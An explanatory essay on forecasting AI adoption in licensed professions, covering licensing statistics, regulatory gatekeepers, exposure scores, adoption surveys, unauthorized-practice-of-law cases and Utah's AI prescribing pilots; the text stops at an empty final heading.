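# Forecasting AI Adoption in Licensed Professions

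## Licensed professions and their gatekeepers

Law, medicine and accounting are licensed professions. In the United States, as in most countries, a person needs government permission to treat patients, represent clients in court or sign an audit of a company's accounts, and anyone who does so without it risks a fine, a court order or prosecution. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now do a good part of the work in these professions, including drafting contracts, reading X-rays and filling in tax returns. But a tool that works may still go unused because a regulator has not approved it, no insurer will cover the result, or the professional who would have to sign for it doesn't want to. Forecasting AI adoption in these professions means estimating how much of the work AI will do by a given date, and in what role, given those obstacles.

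### What a licence is, and how many workers have one

An occupational licence is government permission that a person needs to sell a given kind of work. Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* that licences attach to individual workers rather than firms. Individual states write the great majority of the American requirements, so a company with one national product can face fifty sets of rules for the same task.

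Certification is voluntary. A private body attests that someone has the skill for a job, but people without the certificate may still do that job. American physicians need a state licence to practise, while certification in a specialty such as radiology comes from a private board, and the law does not require it, though hospitals and health insurers often do. The names can be misleading, since a "certified public accountant" holds a state licence. Some states also run their own certification schemes, which reserve a job title but let anyone do the work, and registration schemes, which require people to sign up but not to hold any qualifications.

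In the early 1950s, licensing laws covered about 5% of American workers. Carollo and colleagues put the share above 20% today, using a database of state and federal rules for more than 250 occupations. Most of the growth came from new laws, and the rest came from employment shifting into services, where licences were already common.

Estimates of how common licensing is among US workers in recent years run from about 19% to 29%, largely because researchers count different things. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages* shows that 21.6% of employed people held a licence in 2025. The agency's *Credentials*, based on a separate survey of what jobs require, gives 19.1% for 2023. The OECD's background note *Competition and Regulation in the Professions and Occupations* (2024) cites an older, widely used estimate by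 the economists Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger of 25% for state licences, or 29% with local and federal ones included. "Between a fifth and a quarter" is a fair summary, but a gap between two of these surveys is not evidence of a trend.

Licensing rates vary widely by occupation, and that variation matters more here than the average. In the 2025 figures, 71.3% of healthcare practitioners and technicians held a licence, as did 59.8% of people in legal occupations, a group that includes paralegals. The share was 17.3% in business and financial operations, which includes accountants, and 6.4% among computer and mathematical workers. The people who build AI tools therefore mostly come from a field that rarely requires a licence.

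The share of workers who are licensed varies just as widely among other countries. *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations* (Hartley and Kleiner, 2026) uses surveys from 44 of them and reports shares from roughly 14% in Denmark to more than 40% in India and South Africa. The figures for countries with large informal economies deserve some caution because so much work there is unregulated.

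Licensing laws are also rarely repealed. *What new data tell us about the growth of occupational licensure* (Cramer and Nunn, 2025) reports that between 1950 and 2020, an occupation with a licensing law in one year still had it the next year 99.9% of the time. Over a decade, that compounds to about a 1% chance of repeal. A forecast that requires a legislature to abolish the licence for physicians or lawyers therefore depends on an event that has been very rare in comparable cases. The 99.9% figure does not measure changes to what a licence covers or what its holder may delegate, which legislatures and boards can also make.

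### The arguments for and against

The case for licensing starts with the client's inability to judge the professional's work. Someone with chest pain can't tell whether a doctor's advice is sound, often not even after treatment, because the outcome doesn't depend only on the advice. Economists call such services credence goods. If buyers can't tell good work from bad, sellers can cut quality and still charge the usual price, and the OECD note describes how the market for good work may then fail altogether. Some errors also harm people who never hired the professional. For example, a sloppy audit may suit the company that paid for it but cost its lenders a great deal of money.

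The best evidence that a licence can protect people comes from childbirth. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) uses the fact that American states and municipalities introduced midwifery laws at different times between 1900 and 1940. Requiring midwives to hold a licence reduced maternal mortality by 7–8%. That is a large effect for a licensing requirement, but many midwives at the time had no formal training, so the result is weak evidence on whether a modern profession needs as many as eight years of schooling.

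A licence can also keep out people who would do the work well, which benefits those who already hold one. Nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training, may diagnose and prescribe without a physician's supervision only in some US states. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016) used insurance claims to compare states with stricter and looser rules. It found that stricter rules raised the price of a well-child visit, a routine check-up, by 3–16%, and found no sign of a difference in quality or safety. Where nurse practitioners had more independence, their wages were higher and physicians' wages were lower. This is about as close a parallel to AI as the licensing literature offers, because it involves a cheaper provider who can handle the routine part of the job and a rule about whether a physician must supervise the work.

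The evidence on restricted entry is good for some occupations but thinner for the ones that matter here. Jackson (2023), in *Occupational Licensing and Occupational Mobility*, found that a licensing requirement cuts the chance that a worker switches into an occupation by 2.2 percentage points, or 24%, but the underlying list of jobs excludes those with above-average earnings, such as lawyers and physicians. Cruder figures for physicians, by Joshua Gottlieb and Sean Nicholson, appear in Conversable Economist's *Occupational Licensing US and International* (2026). From 1980 to 2025 the US population grew by 50% while first-year places at MD-granting schools grew by 34%, and in 2025 there were 2.3 applicants for each place. The count omits schools of osteopathic medicine, whose graduates can also get a full licence, so it somewhat overstates how restricted entry is.

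Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, estimate that licensing causes an average net loss of 12% of occupational surplus, the total gain that workers and consumers get from an occupation's existence. Consumers do seem to value licensing, since their greater willingness to pay offsets 80% of the higher prices. But the 12% estimate comes from occupations that some states license and others don't. Every state licenses physicians and lawyers, so it should not be applied to them.

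The OECD note suggests that the evidence on quality is so weak partly because licensing rules mostly check inputs, such as years of training and exam passes, and don't examine the quality of the work itself. A developer can measure an AI tool's error rate on ten thousand cases, but a rule based on a person's schooling provides no way to use the result.

The history of licensing shows evidence of both motives, protecting the public and protecting the profession. Carollo and colleagues found that states licensed occupations earlier and more widely where mistakes could seriously harm consumers. They also found, across nine major occupations, that the probability of regulation rose by more than 20 percentage points within five years of the founding of a state professional association. The mix of motives matters for forecasting because good trial data should be more likely to persuade a board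 worried about patients than one worried about its members' fees.

### Who can refuse

A gatekeeper is a person or body that must consent before AI can be used in a given way, and a barrier is a condition the gatekeeper sets for that use. Six kinds of gatekeeper recur across the professions.

- A licensing board can refuse someone the right to practise, and can order an unlicensed person or company to stop selling work that the law reserves for licence holders.
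- A product regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration for medical software, can refuse to let a company market a tool for a particular use.
- A court can refuse a filing, a piece of evidence or a would-be representative that does not meet its rules.
- An insurer that covers professionals against claims for bad work can refuse to cover work done with AI, or done with it in a certain way.
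- A payer, which may be a health insurer, a government programme or a corporate client, can refuse to pay for work that no licensed person did.
- The professional who signs can refuse to use the tool at all, or to put a name to its output.

A board or regulator can make a use of AI illegal, while a payer can only make it unprofitable. The OECD note still counts the payer's power as a real form of exclusive right, because if insurance reimburses only a licensed specialist, few patients will go to anyone else, even if the law allows it.

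Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University who wrote a book on licensing boards, describes them in Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025) as largely self-regulatory, with decisions made by members of the profession who know their trade far better than they know the effects of regulation. Allensworth watched the Tennessee board for alarm installers deal with a start-up founder who was selling face-recognition software to schools and hospitals to flag people who should not be on the premises. Nobody involved disputed that the software worked. The board decided that the founder's work was close enough to installing alarms to require a licence, which would have taken months to get. By the founder's account, competitors caught up in the meantime and the business failed. This is one anecdote, from a trade that Tennessee has since stopped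 licensing.

### AI with and without a signature

The number of these gatekeepers a tool must satisfy depends heavily on whether a professional checks its output. Assistive AI produces output that a licensed professional reviews and signs, while autonomous AI produces output that takes effect without a professional reviewing the individual case.

Suppose a family doctor orders a chest X-ray for a patient with a persistent cough. In the assistive version, software analyses the image, marks a suspicious spot on the left lung and drafts a report. A radiologist (a physician who specialises in reading medical images) checks the mark against the image, edits the draft and signs it. In the autonomous version, the software finds nothing abnormal and sends a report saying so to the family doctor without a radiologist opening the image.

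The same software, with the same error rate, could be used with or without a radiologist's signature. If a radiologist signs, a licensed person has practised medicine, and the payer can pay that person and the patient can sue them for malpractice if a tumour was missed. Without a radiologist, someone has to decide whether the software is practising medicine, who gets paid, and who is responsible for a missed tumour.

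Whether a use is autonomous or assistive depends on whether a professional reviews the individual case. If a radiologist audits one in twenty of the software's reports a week later, the other nineteen are still autonomous. If the software only moves urgent scans to the front of the queue and a radiologist still reads every scan, the use is assistive. A hospital can also mix the two, for instance by letting software clear the plainly normal images and sending the rest to a radiologist, and it then makes sense to ask what share of scans is handled each way.

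Assistive AI has an easier path partly because it fits the way professions already supervise work. According to the OECD note, some places let an unlicensed employee do regulated work as long as a fully licensed professional supervises. Lawyers, for example, have long signed documents drafted by paralegals. Software can draft for a lawyer under the same arrangement, often without a rule change.

### Why capability alone makes a poor forecast

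A common way to predict AI's effect on an occupation is to ask which of its tasks AI can do. This measures exposure, the share of tasks that AI could technically do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it. In an unlicensed trade, there may be few barriers between exposure and actual use. Lovén (2026) argues in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* that in licensed professions, AI can produce more and more of the substance of the work while the law still requires a licensed physician to prescribe and a licensed attorney to appear in court. This is an opinion piece without data, but the legal point is plainly right, so a tool can do nearly all of a task without removing the human from it.

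A forecast based only on a tool's capability can greatly overstate its chance of adoption. Suppose an autonomous tool already works perfectly but needs five consents, each with an 80% chance of arriving by 2030. A forecaster who looked only at the technology would put the chance of adoption by then at 100%. If the consents were independent, the chance of getting all five would be about 33% (0.8⁵). In practice they are not independent, because an insurer is more likely to cover a tool that a regulator has already approved, so the true chance is above 33% but no higher than 80%.

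Licensing boards can also delay adoption, which makes its timing harder to forecast. Doctors could see patients by video for years before many did. According to Allensworth, licensing boards resisted the practice until the Covid pandemic made their objections hard to sustain. Someone forecasting telemedicine in 2015 from the quality of video calls would have been tracking the wrong variable. Even after the boards gave way, a doctor needed a licence in the patient's state, so the national market that the technology made possible did not appear.

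Someone who knows how slowly boards move may also wrongly conclude that AI will hardly affect these professions, overlooking assistive use, which can spread through a law firm or a hospital with few new approvals. Clients can also bypass the profession by asking a chatbot for a contract, which it produces in seconds. Rules against unauthorized practice of law would let the authorities pursue an unlicensed human who drafted the contract, but Allensworth notes that with a chatbot it is hard to know whether to sue the user who typed the request or the company that built the model. Allensworth expects the pressure to force the bodies that regulate lawyers to redefine the practice of law and exclude some work that now needs a licence.

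## Defining and measuring adoption

Nobody can score a forecast such as "AI will take over legal work" until the forecaster says what would count. It could refer to any of five outcomes:

- The use is legal, meaning that no statute, licensing rule or product regulation forbids it.
- Some professionals use AI, at least now and then.
- Professionals use AI in a given share of cases, such as 40% of tax returns. This is the adoption share.
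- AI handles a given share of cases autonomously.
- Employment or pay in the profession changes.

Any of these measures can change while the others stay the same. In a hypothetical firm of 100 lawyers, 90 use AI every week to find precedents and draft letters, and a lawyer reads and signs everything that goes out. Use among lawyers is 90%, the autonomous share is zero, and the firm may not have cut any jobs. The adoption share could be high or low, because the 90 may use AI on every matter or on one in twenty.

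Firms seem to use AI more to assist workers than to replace them. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney et al., 2026) used a Census Bureau survey of American businesses in all industries. Among firms that used AI, 66% used it only to help workers with their tasks, and only 2% had AI-related job cuts. In the professions, Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* found that 40% of respondents worked in organisations using generative AI, which writes text or produces other content on request. Only 15% reported agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks without instructions at each step. The 15% figure does not measure autonomous use, because a lawyer may still check the finished document before it goes to the client.

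### How researchers build exposure scores

Many forecasts about AI and jobs start from exposure, which is none of the five outcomes. The best-known scores come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They took the tasks that the US Department of Labor lists for each occupation in its O*NET database and had people and a language model rate them. A task scores 1 if a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) could at least halve the time it takes with no loss of quality. It scores 0.5 if that would require extra software built on top of the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is the average over its tasks:

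exposure = (sum of task scores) ÷ (number of tasks)

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) lists the resulting scores for 923 occupations. Paralegals score 0.500, or six points from 12 tasks. This could mean that a chatbot speeds up six tasks and is useless for the other six, or that AI could speed up all 12, but only with specialised software. People tend to read the score as "AI can do half of a paralegal's job", which is only one possible interpretation.

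Radiologists score 0.483, accountants and auditors 0.550, tax preparers 0.625 and court reporters 0.964. Administrative law judges score 0.500, the same as paralegals. A law firm can decide for itself to hire fewer paralegals, but replacing judges with software would generally require a change in the law. The scores don't reflect this difference because they leave out everyone whose approval adoption requires.

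Eloundou and colleagues warned that feasibility does not guarantee automation, and that their measure does not separate helping workers from displacing them. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) traces how later policy studies kept using the scores but often left out the warnings. The ratings also reflect what language models could do in early 2023, which is a long time ago in this field.

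The scores are hard to update. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) describes an attempt to apply the 2023 rules with three newer models as raters. The models agreed on only 57–73% of task labels, and average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 depending on the model. That is a very wide range for a measure that other studies treat as a fixed property of a job. The instability is avoidable, since the paper's own index gave similar results with three different raters. Still, I would not treat any single score as the percentage of work about to disappear, and I would use the scores, at most, to rank occupations.

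### The gap between exposure and use

Eloundou and colleagues rated the O*NET task "Authorize drug refills and provide prescription information to pharmacies" as fully exposed. Anthropic compared such ratings with records of how people use its Claude models, and had not seen anyone use Claude for this task. Its researchers list legal constraints and human verification among the possible reasons why use falls short of what is feasible. The gap can also be large where licences are rare. In computer and mathematical occupations, AI could in theory speed up 94% of the work, but Claude covered only 33%.

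Usage records are also limited because a platform's users are not a representative sample of the workforce. Yin and Ogut (2026) report in *Who Uses AI?* that computer and mathematical workers account for 32% of conversations on the consumer version of Claude but only 3.4% of US employment. When they reweighted a Claude-based exposure score to match the workforce, its estimated association with employment shrank by 93% and became statistically indistinguishable from zero. In medicine, for example, a low count on one platform could simply mean that doctors use a different product.

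Surveys can measure adoption by asking workers directly. In *From Exposure to Adoption*, Henseke (2026) used face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries. Interviewers asked whether people used AI at work that "simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations", and gave ChatGPT as one example. Henseke then compared the answers with an index of each occupation's exposure to AI, built with rating rules adapted from *GPTs are GPTs*.

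Overall, 12% of workers said they used AI. The share rose from 1.5% in the least exposed fifth of the workforce to nearly 25% in the most exposed fifth. Exposure is therefore a good guide to who uses AI, but about three-quarters of the most exposed workers did not use it. The link between exposure and use also varied widely by country. In Romania and Portugal, even workers in highly exposed occupations rarely used AI. Within the same occupation, exposure translated into use more often among people with higher education, more abstract work and more say in how their organisation ran.

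The study was published in 2026, but most of the interviews took place in the first half of 2024, so its adoption figures are out of date. Henseke cites US surveys in which AI use at work rose from 26% in late 2024 to 43% in early 2026. The pattern is probably more durable than the percentages. Henseke also detected no effect of AI use on whether workers reported that technology had removed or created tasks, which is some evidence that use can spread well before jobs change. The study did not compare licensed with unlicensed work, so it does not isolate the effect of licensing.

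### What each data source counts

Official statistics on AI use look wildly inconsistent at first. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, compares three American surveys from November and December 2025:

| Survey | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau business survey | Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
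| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workers whose firm uses large language models | 54% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workers whose firm uses any AI | 78% |

All four can be roughly right. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but those firms employ only around 27% of workers. Large firms use AI more, so the share of firms that use AI is much lower than the share of workers employed by such firms. Some of those workers may never use AI themselves.

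Measured adoption also depends on how the survey question is worded. Until late 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", then changed the question to cover any business function. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), measured use jumped from about 10% to 17%. Anyone who scored a forecast of the old series against the new one would have mistaken the change in wording for rapid growth in adoption. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) shows that the figure then stayed between 17% and 20% under the new wording through May 2026.

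These surveys are too coarse for licensed professions. Allen puts AI adoption at 33% of firms and 62% of workers in "professional services", a category that combines lawyers and accountants with advertising agencies, engineers and computer services firms. Readers cannot separate lawyers from the rest using the published data, which also do not show how many cases involved AI.

Regulators' counts are more specific but mostly measure what is legal. The Food and Drug Administration's list of AI-enabled medical devices, for example, shows what companies may sell, but a hospital can buy an authorised product and never use it. Billing claims come closest to measuring the share of services that use AI, because each claim records a service to a particular patient. But a claim shows AI use only if the payer has a separate code for it, so a radiologist who uses AI in an ordinary scan reading may submit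 the same bill as before. Law and accounting have no comparable public record of individual jobs, which is one reason people rely so heavily on surveys by companies that sell to those professions.

### Reading the 74% figure

One of these surveys, Thomson Reuters' *Future of Professionals Report 2026* (2026), found that 74% of professionals use AI tools several times a week. According to LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Future of Professionals Report Warns of Widening Gap* (2026), the main finding is that AI adoption is no longer the obstacle. That may be true of occasional use by individuals, but it does not follow for the other four outcomes.

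The 74% comes from a survey of 1,816 people in 62 countries, conducted in March and April 2026. They work in law, tax, audit, accounting, compliance, risk and global trade, so "professionals" here does not include doctors. The company's description of the survey omits the response rate and how respondents were chosen. For its separate survey in late 2025, the Thomson Reuters Institute drew the sample from the company's own lists and screened out people unfamiliar with AI. If the company recruited for the 74% survey in the same way, people with little interest in AI would be missing from the denominator.

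Readers also misread the denominator in that earlier survey, which reports that 82% use generative AI at least weekly. That figure covers only current users. If 60% of respondents used generative AI at all, 49% of all respondents would use it at least weekly.

"AI tools" is also a loose category. The 74% includes both lawyers who ask a chatbot to shorten emails three days a week and lawyers who draft every contract with AI. Their answers don't show what share of their client work involved AI, or whether anyone checked that work.

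Thomson Reuters, which sponsored the survey, sells CoCounsel, an AI product for professionals, and argues in its report that general-purpose tools are not good enough for work where errors have serious consequences. The company benefits if law firms believe that their competitors already use AI and that they need a specialised product. It therefore had little reason to choose a stricter question, though this doesn't make the number false.

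Allen's figures allow a rough check of the 74%. In November 2025, 62% of American workers in professional services used generative AI at work. Across all industries, about 86% of people who used it at all had used it in the previous week. If that ratio holds in professional services, about 54% of workers there used it weekly. Growth over the following months could explain some of the gap, and the countries and occupations differ. But "several times a week" is a stricter test than once a week, which makes the gap harder to explain. I suspect the 74% is too high for the professions as a whole, though not absurdly so.

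### Turning a slogan into a question

"AI will replace paralegals" sounds like a forecast about employment, so employment is the natural outcome to choose. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes yearly estimates by occupation in its Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics, with a separate category for paralegals and legal assistants. A version that someone could score is:

*Will the Bureau's estimate of US employment of paralegals and legal assistants for May 2030 be at least 25% below its estimate for May 2025?*

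This question specifies a date, a threshold, a population and a data source. The 25% threshold is a judgement call. A 5% fall could be noise or the result of a mild recession, and requiring every paralegal job to disappear would make the question trivial. Giving probabilities for falls of at least 10%, 25% and 50% shows whether the forecaster expects a modest decline or a collapse. These probabilities must not rise as the threshold gets stricter.

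The forecast should account for limits in the Bureau's data. The Bureau pools about three years of employer responses for each estimate, so a collapse that began in 2029 would only partly show up in the May 2030 figure. The survey also leaves out self-employed people. The government periodically revises its list of occupations, so the question needs a rule for changes to the paralegal category. One option is to use the successor category the Bureau names, and to cancel the question if it doesn't name one.

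The question does not mention AI, since adding "because of AI" would turn the scoring into an argument about causes. Employment can also fall because of a recession, outsourcing or a change of job titles, and Frank and colleagues found that conditions in AI-exposed occupations were already getting worse before ChatGPT appeared. It is better to ask a second question about the number of paralegals per lawyer in the same data, which removes some of the effect of a general slump in legal work. Employment could also hold steady while AI does most of the drafting, if cheaper legal work brings in enough new clients.

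Someone who cares about that possibility needs to ask about the adoption share instead, for example whether paralegals use AI on at least half of their matters by 2030. The official surveys discussed here can't settle that question. The forecaster would have to arrange a survey of a random sample of paralegals and decide on its wording before making the forecast.

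## Licences and practice rules

Professional licensing keeps AI out mainly by reserving certain acts, such as giving legal advice or prescribing a drug, for licence holders. Software can't hold a licence, so a company that sells either service with no licensed person behind it faces the same legal risks as an unlicensed person.

Most states also stop non-lawyers from owning a law firm or sharing its fees. A software company therefore can't hire lawyers, have AI do most of the drafting and operate as a law firm. In *Law Jobs*, Taylor Poppe (2025) argues that these limits have hindered outside investment and entrenched a business model built around the legal profession. The company can still sell its software to existing firms, but those firms decide how much to use it.

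Practice rules usually require a named professional to supervise and sign the work. This allows assistive AI but limits how much work one professional can complete. If AI drafts a contract in a minute and a lawyer needs 20 minutes to check it, the lawyer can sign at most 24 contracts in an eight-hour day. Cutting the drafting time to five seconds won't raise that limit, but a model that makes fewer mistakes might, if the lawyer checks its drafts less carefully as a result.

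### Who decides what counts as legal practice

State law governs the unauthorized practice of law, the offence of providing legal services without a licence. Texas is a useful example because it acted against software early. According to the House Research Organization's *Exemptions for legal self-help materials from law practice definition* (1999), an analysis for state legislators, the Texas statute allowed only members of the State Bar to give legal advice or provide any other service that takes legal skill, such as preparing a will or a contract. The legislature wrote this definition of law practice, but judges could add to it.

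A committee appointed by the Texas Supreme Court enforces the statute by investigating possible violations and filing lawsuits. In the late 1990s it had six lawyers and three lay members, according to Quimbee's *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc*, so lawyers had the majority in deciding whether to sue their competitors. The state's voluntary bar association set up the first such committee in 1932. A court opinion on vLex, a legal database, gives its original name as the Committee on the Lay and Corporate Encroachment of the Practice of Law. Unauthorized practice can also be a crime in Texas, including a felony for repeat offenders.

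Other states draw the boundary elsewhere. In 1994 the Virginia bar said that a non-lawyer could give legal advice to a regular employer and use the title "general counsel", according to a law review article by Spahn. Virginia later required in-house lawyers to register or get certified. In *Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies* (2026), IAALS, a legal-reform institute at the University of Denver, complains that the rules are vague, inconsistently enforced and applied differently across all 50 states.

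### Where information becomes advice

Anyone may publish information about the law, but only a lawyer may advise a particular person on what to do about it. Suppose a Texan asks a chatbot about wills. A reply that a typed will needs two witnesses is information. If the chatbot asks about the user's children and property, recommends a trust instead and drafts the document, it has done much of what a lawyer would do.

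Courts have not agreed on when self-help legal products count as practising law. In 1992 a Dallas appeals court held that even a self-help manual on wills was unauthorized practice, because its author was not a lawyer. Truth on the Market's *Lawyers vs. software* (2011) describes a suit against LegalZoom, a website that prepares legal documents from customers' answers. It explains that Missouri law allowed a company to provide a legal form but not "personal advice as to legal remedies". LegalZoom settled, so no jury decided whether it was selling forms or advice. Fortune (2011) counted only one earlier court ruling on self-help legal software.

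A bankruptcy case in the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, arguably belongs in that count too. FindLaw's *Software Provider Liable for Unauthorized Practice of Law in Ninth Circuit* describes the conduct that made the vendor liable. The vendor's website offered advice on loopholes and compared the service to a "top-notch bankruptcy lawyer". The software also determined where to put the user's information, selected which exemptions to claim and supplied the legal citations. The court limited its decision to those facts. A modern chatbot can easily give guidance as personal as the software's, but its provider may be safer if it doesn't advertise legal expertise.

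Whether using software is lawful can also depend on who operates it. Techdirt's *Website Busted For Not Having A Law License* (2007) mentions an insurance agent who got into trouble for helping a client draw up a will with a Quicken product. The client could lawfully have used the same program alone. Restricting the helper but not the software is a strange way to protect consumers, and it pushes people towards using AI without human help.

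*Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"*, an opinion piece circulated by CLEAR, an association of licensing bodies, argues that the distinction between information and advice becomes harder to maintain once AI evaluates someone's circumstances and recommends an action. It proposes leaving the algorithms unlicensed and making the organisations that deploy them responsible for testing, human oversight and foreseeable harm. This would give developers standards to meet, which a ban on unlicensed advice does not.

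### Parsons Technology and DoNotPay

In the late 1990s the Iowa company Parsons Technology sold Quicken Family Lawyer, a consumer program that asked users questions, selected forms based on their answers and produced completed documents. According to PastPaperHero's *Unauthorized Practice of Law Comm. v. Parsons Tech., Inc*, the program displayed a disclaimer advising users to consult an attorney. Texas's Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee sued anyway. In January 1999 a federal judge in Dallas ruled that selling the program was unauthorized practice and banned its sale statewide.

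The software industry took the dispute to the legislature. Supporters of an exemption pointed out that nobody had documented a consumer complaint about self-help legal materials, and that six other states already protected publishers of such materials. Opponents replied that a program that gives an opinion based on a user's facts should require a licence, as a person would. They also argued that people harmed by bad software, unlike those harmed by a bad lawyer, could not seek a remedy from the courts or the State Bar. Parsons and another software seller sent witnesses to support the bill at the committee hearing. No witness opposed it, even though it took work away from lawyers.

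Texas passed an exemption, effective immediately, under which software is not the practice of law if the product states "clearly and conspicuously" that it is no substitute for an attorney's advice. In *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc.* (1999), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, cancelled the ban on Parsons's software on June 29, a little over five months after the ruling that imposed it.

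*H.B. No. 1507* (1999) narrowed the work reserved for licensed lawyers in Texas but kept the licence itself, so the survival rate of licensing laws doesn't capture the change. The bill's exemption extends to products sold through a website. Read literally, it could protect a chatbot with a prominent disclaimer. But the legislators had form-filling programs in mind, and a court might hesitate to apply the exemption to a system that can argue a case.

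DoNotPay tested the boundary again with a subscription service that it promoted as "the world's first robot lawyer". Its chief executive, Joshua Browder, planned to have an AI assistant help a defendant fight a traffic ticket, but gave up after threats of jail. DoNotPay eventually paid a penalty for deceptive advertising, not for practising without a licence. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged in September 2024 that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired attorneys to check the quality of its legal features.

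The FTC's final order, approved in January 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers. It also prohibits the company from claiming, without evidence, that its service performs like a real lawyer. The FTC wrote to public commenters on the case that the order also covers other professional services. A company with good test results could satisfy the FTC and still face a suit from a state bar, because proof of quality is no defence to unauthorized practice of law.

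### The routes regulators have opened for legal AI

A regulatory sandbox lets companies operate under relaxed rules while a regulator monitors the results. Utah's Supreme Court opened one for legal services in 2020, which can admit services where non-lawyers or software give legal advice. Arizona instead abolished its ban on non-lawyer ownership and fee-sharing from 2021, and had licensed more than 100 firms under the new rules by 2025. Those firms still need lawyers to practise law, so the reform lets an AI company share in a law firm's revenue but doesn't remove the need for a lawyer's signature. Taylor Poppe cites other scholars who conclude that, despite various reforms from above, "little has fundamentally changed". The number of new licences may be a poor measure of the number of AI services.

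A non-prosecution policy is quicker to adopt. The regulator publishes a list of the kinds of legal AI it won't prioritise for enforcement, without changing the underlying law. Colorado has adopted one, and IAALS drew on the state's experience and two years of meetings with more than 250 people to write a toolkit for other states. The institute argues for these policies mainly because of their speed, since a rule that takes several years to write may be out of date before it applies to anyone. But a regulator can withdraw such a policy as easily as it issued it, so the policy may not reassure an investor deciding whether to fund a legal AI company for ten years.

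In England, a regulator can license the business itself. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates most law firms in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses a language model to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The firm needs the client's approval before taking any step, and named solicitors remain accountable for the output. Most US states would have trouble copying this arrangement while they keep their ownership bans, at least for firms with outside investors.

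### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has gone further in medicine, through a separate programme that covers any industry. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive particular state rules for a company for a limited time if the agency that regulates the industry agrees, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions* page. AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) adds that federal as well as state laws reserve prescribing to licensed professionals. A state can't waive federal law, so Utah's pilots depend on the Food and Drug Administration, which has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

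The first prescribing pilot began in January 2026 with Doctronic, an AI service that renews existing prescriptions for $4. Patients confirm that they live in Utah, choose from about 190 medicines and answer some questions. The AI may not start a new treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances. Physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescription goes out, and the next 1,000 after it goes out. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, the system then works on its own unless its rules require a clinician, and about 10% of cases are randomly sampled for safety review.

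The pilot has been small. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites figures the company gave the state, which show that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests from January to September. Not all of these were autonomous, since physicians were still approving every renewal in April. In July, the company had not yet moved to full automation but expected to do so soon.

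Fewer than 600 completed renewals in nine months is at most 67 a month. If only completed renewals count towards the thresholds, a group of medicines would take nearly 19 months at that pace to reach the 1,250 needed for the last stage, even if every patient needed a drug from that group. Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lasts 12 months. If every request counts, one group could reach the last stage in about five months, but the requests are spread over many groups. Either way, the state would have to extend the agreement, or demand would have to grow quickly, before autonomous renewal became common.

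The safety evidence is thin so far. Doctronic reports 97% agreement with human doctors and no adverse events. Both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI in 13 renewals that raised safety concerns, but this doesn't give an error rate without the number of renewals reviewed. Alan Smith, a family physician who chairs the state's medical licensing board, objects that a renewal is also a chance to notice changes in a patient's condition. Some of the medicines need blood tests to be safe, and researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* found no public evidence that the system can access the results. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania says that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. He doesn't oppose AI prescribing but wants it to meet standards like those for doctors.

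Smith and the other board members learned about the pilot from the news. In April, 11 of the 14 called for its immediate suspension. The state refused the next day, saying that physicians were still reviewing every refill. It also reminded the members that their board only advises the department (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). A forecaster who asked doctors on the licensing board about the pilot would probably have given it very little chance, but the necessary consent came from officials with a mandate to test AI.

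In October 2026 Utah allowed an AI to issue first prescriptions as well. Nolla Health's system treats acne, chooses from a short list of topical medicines and costs from $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews decisions after the fact for the next 400. The system becomes fully autonomous after that, with the physician checking only a weekly sample.

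Nolla could reach autonomy sooner than Doctronic, even though its first prescriptions seem like a bigger step than Doctronic's renewals. This is because Nolla's thresholds count patients in total, while Doctronic's start again for each group of medicines. Nolla's contract with the state, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), runs for 12 months from launch and covers only the service in its proposal. It also prohibits Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Utah had four such medical pilots and that two large local health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on to the experiment.

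### New limits on who may do the work

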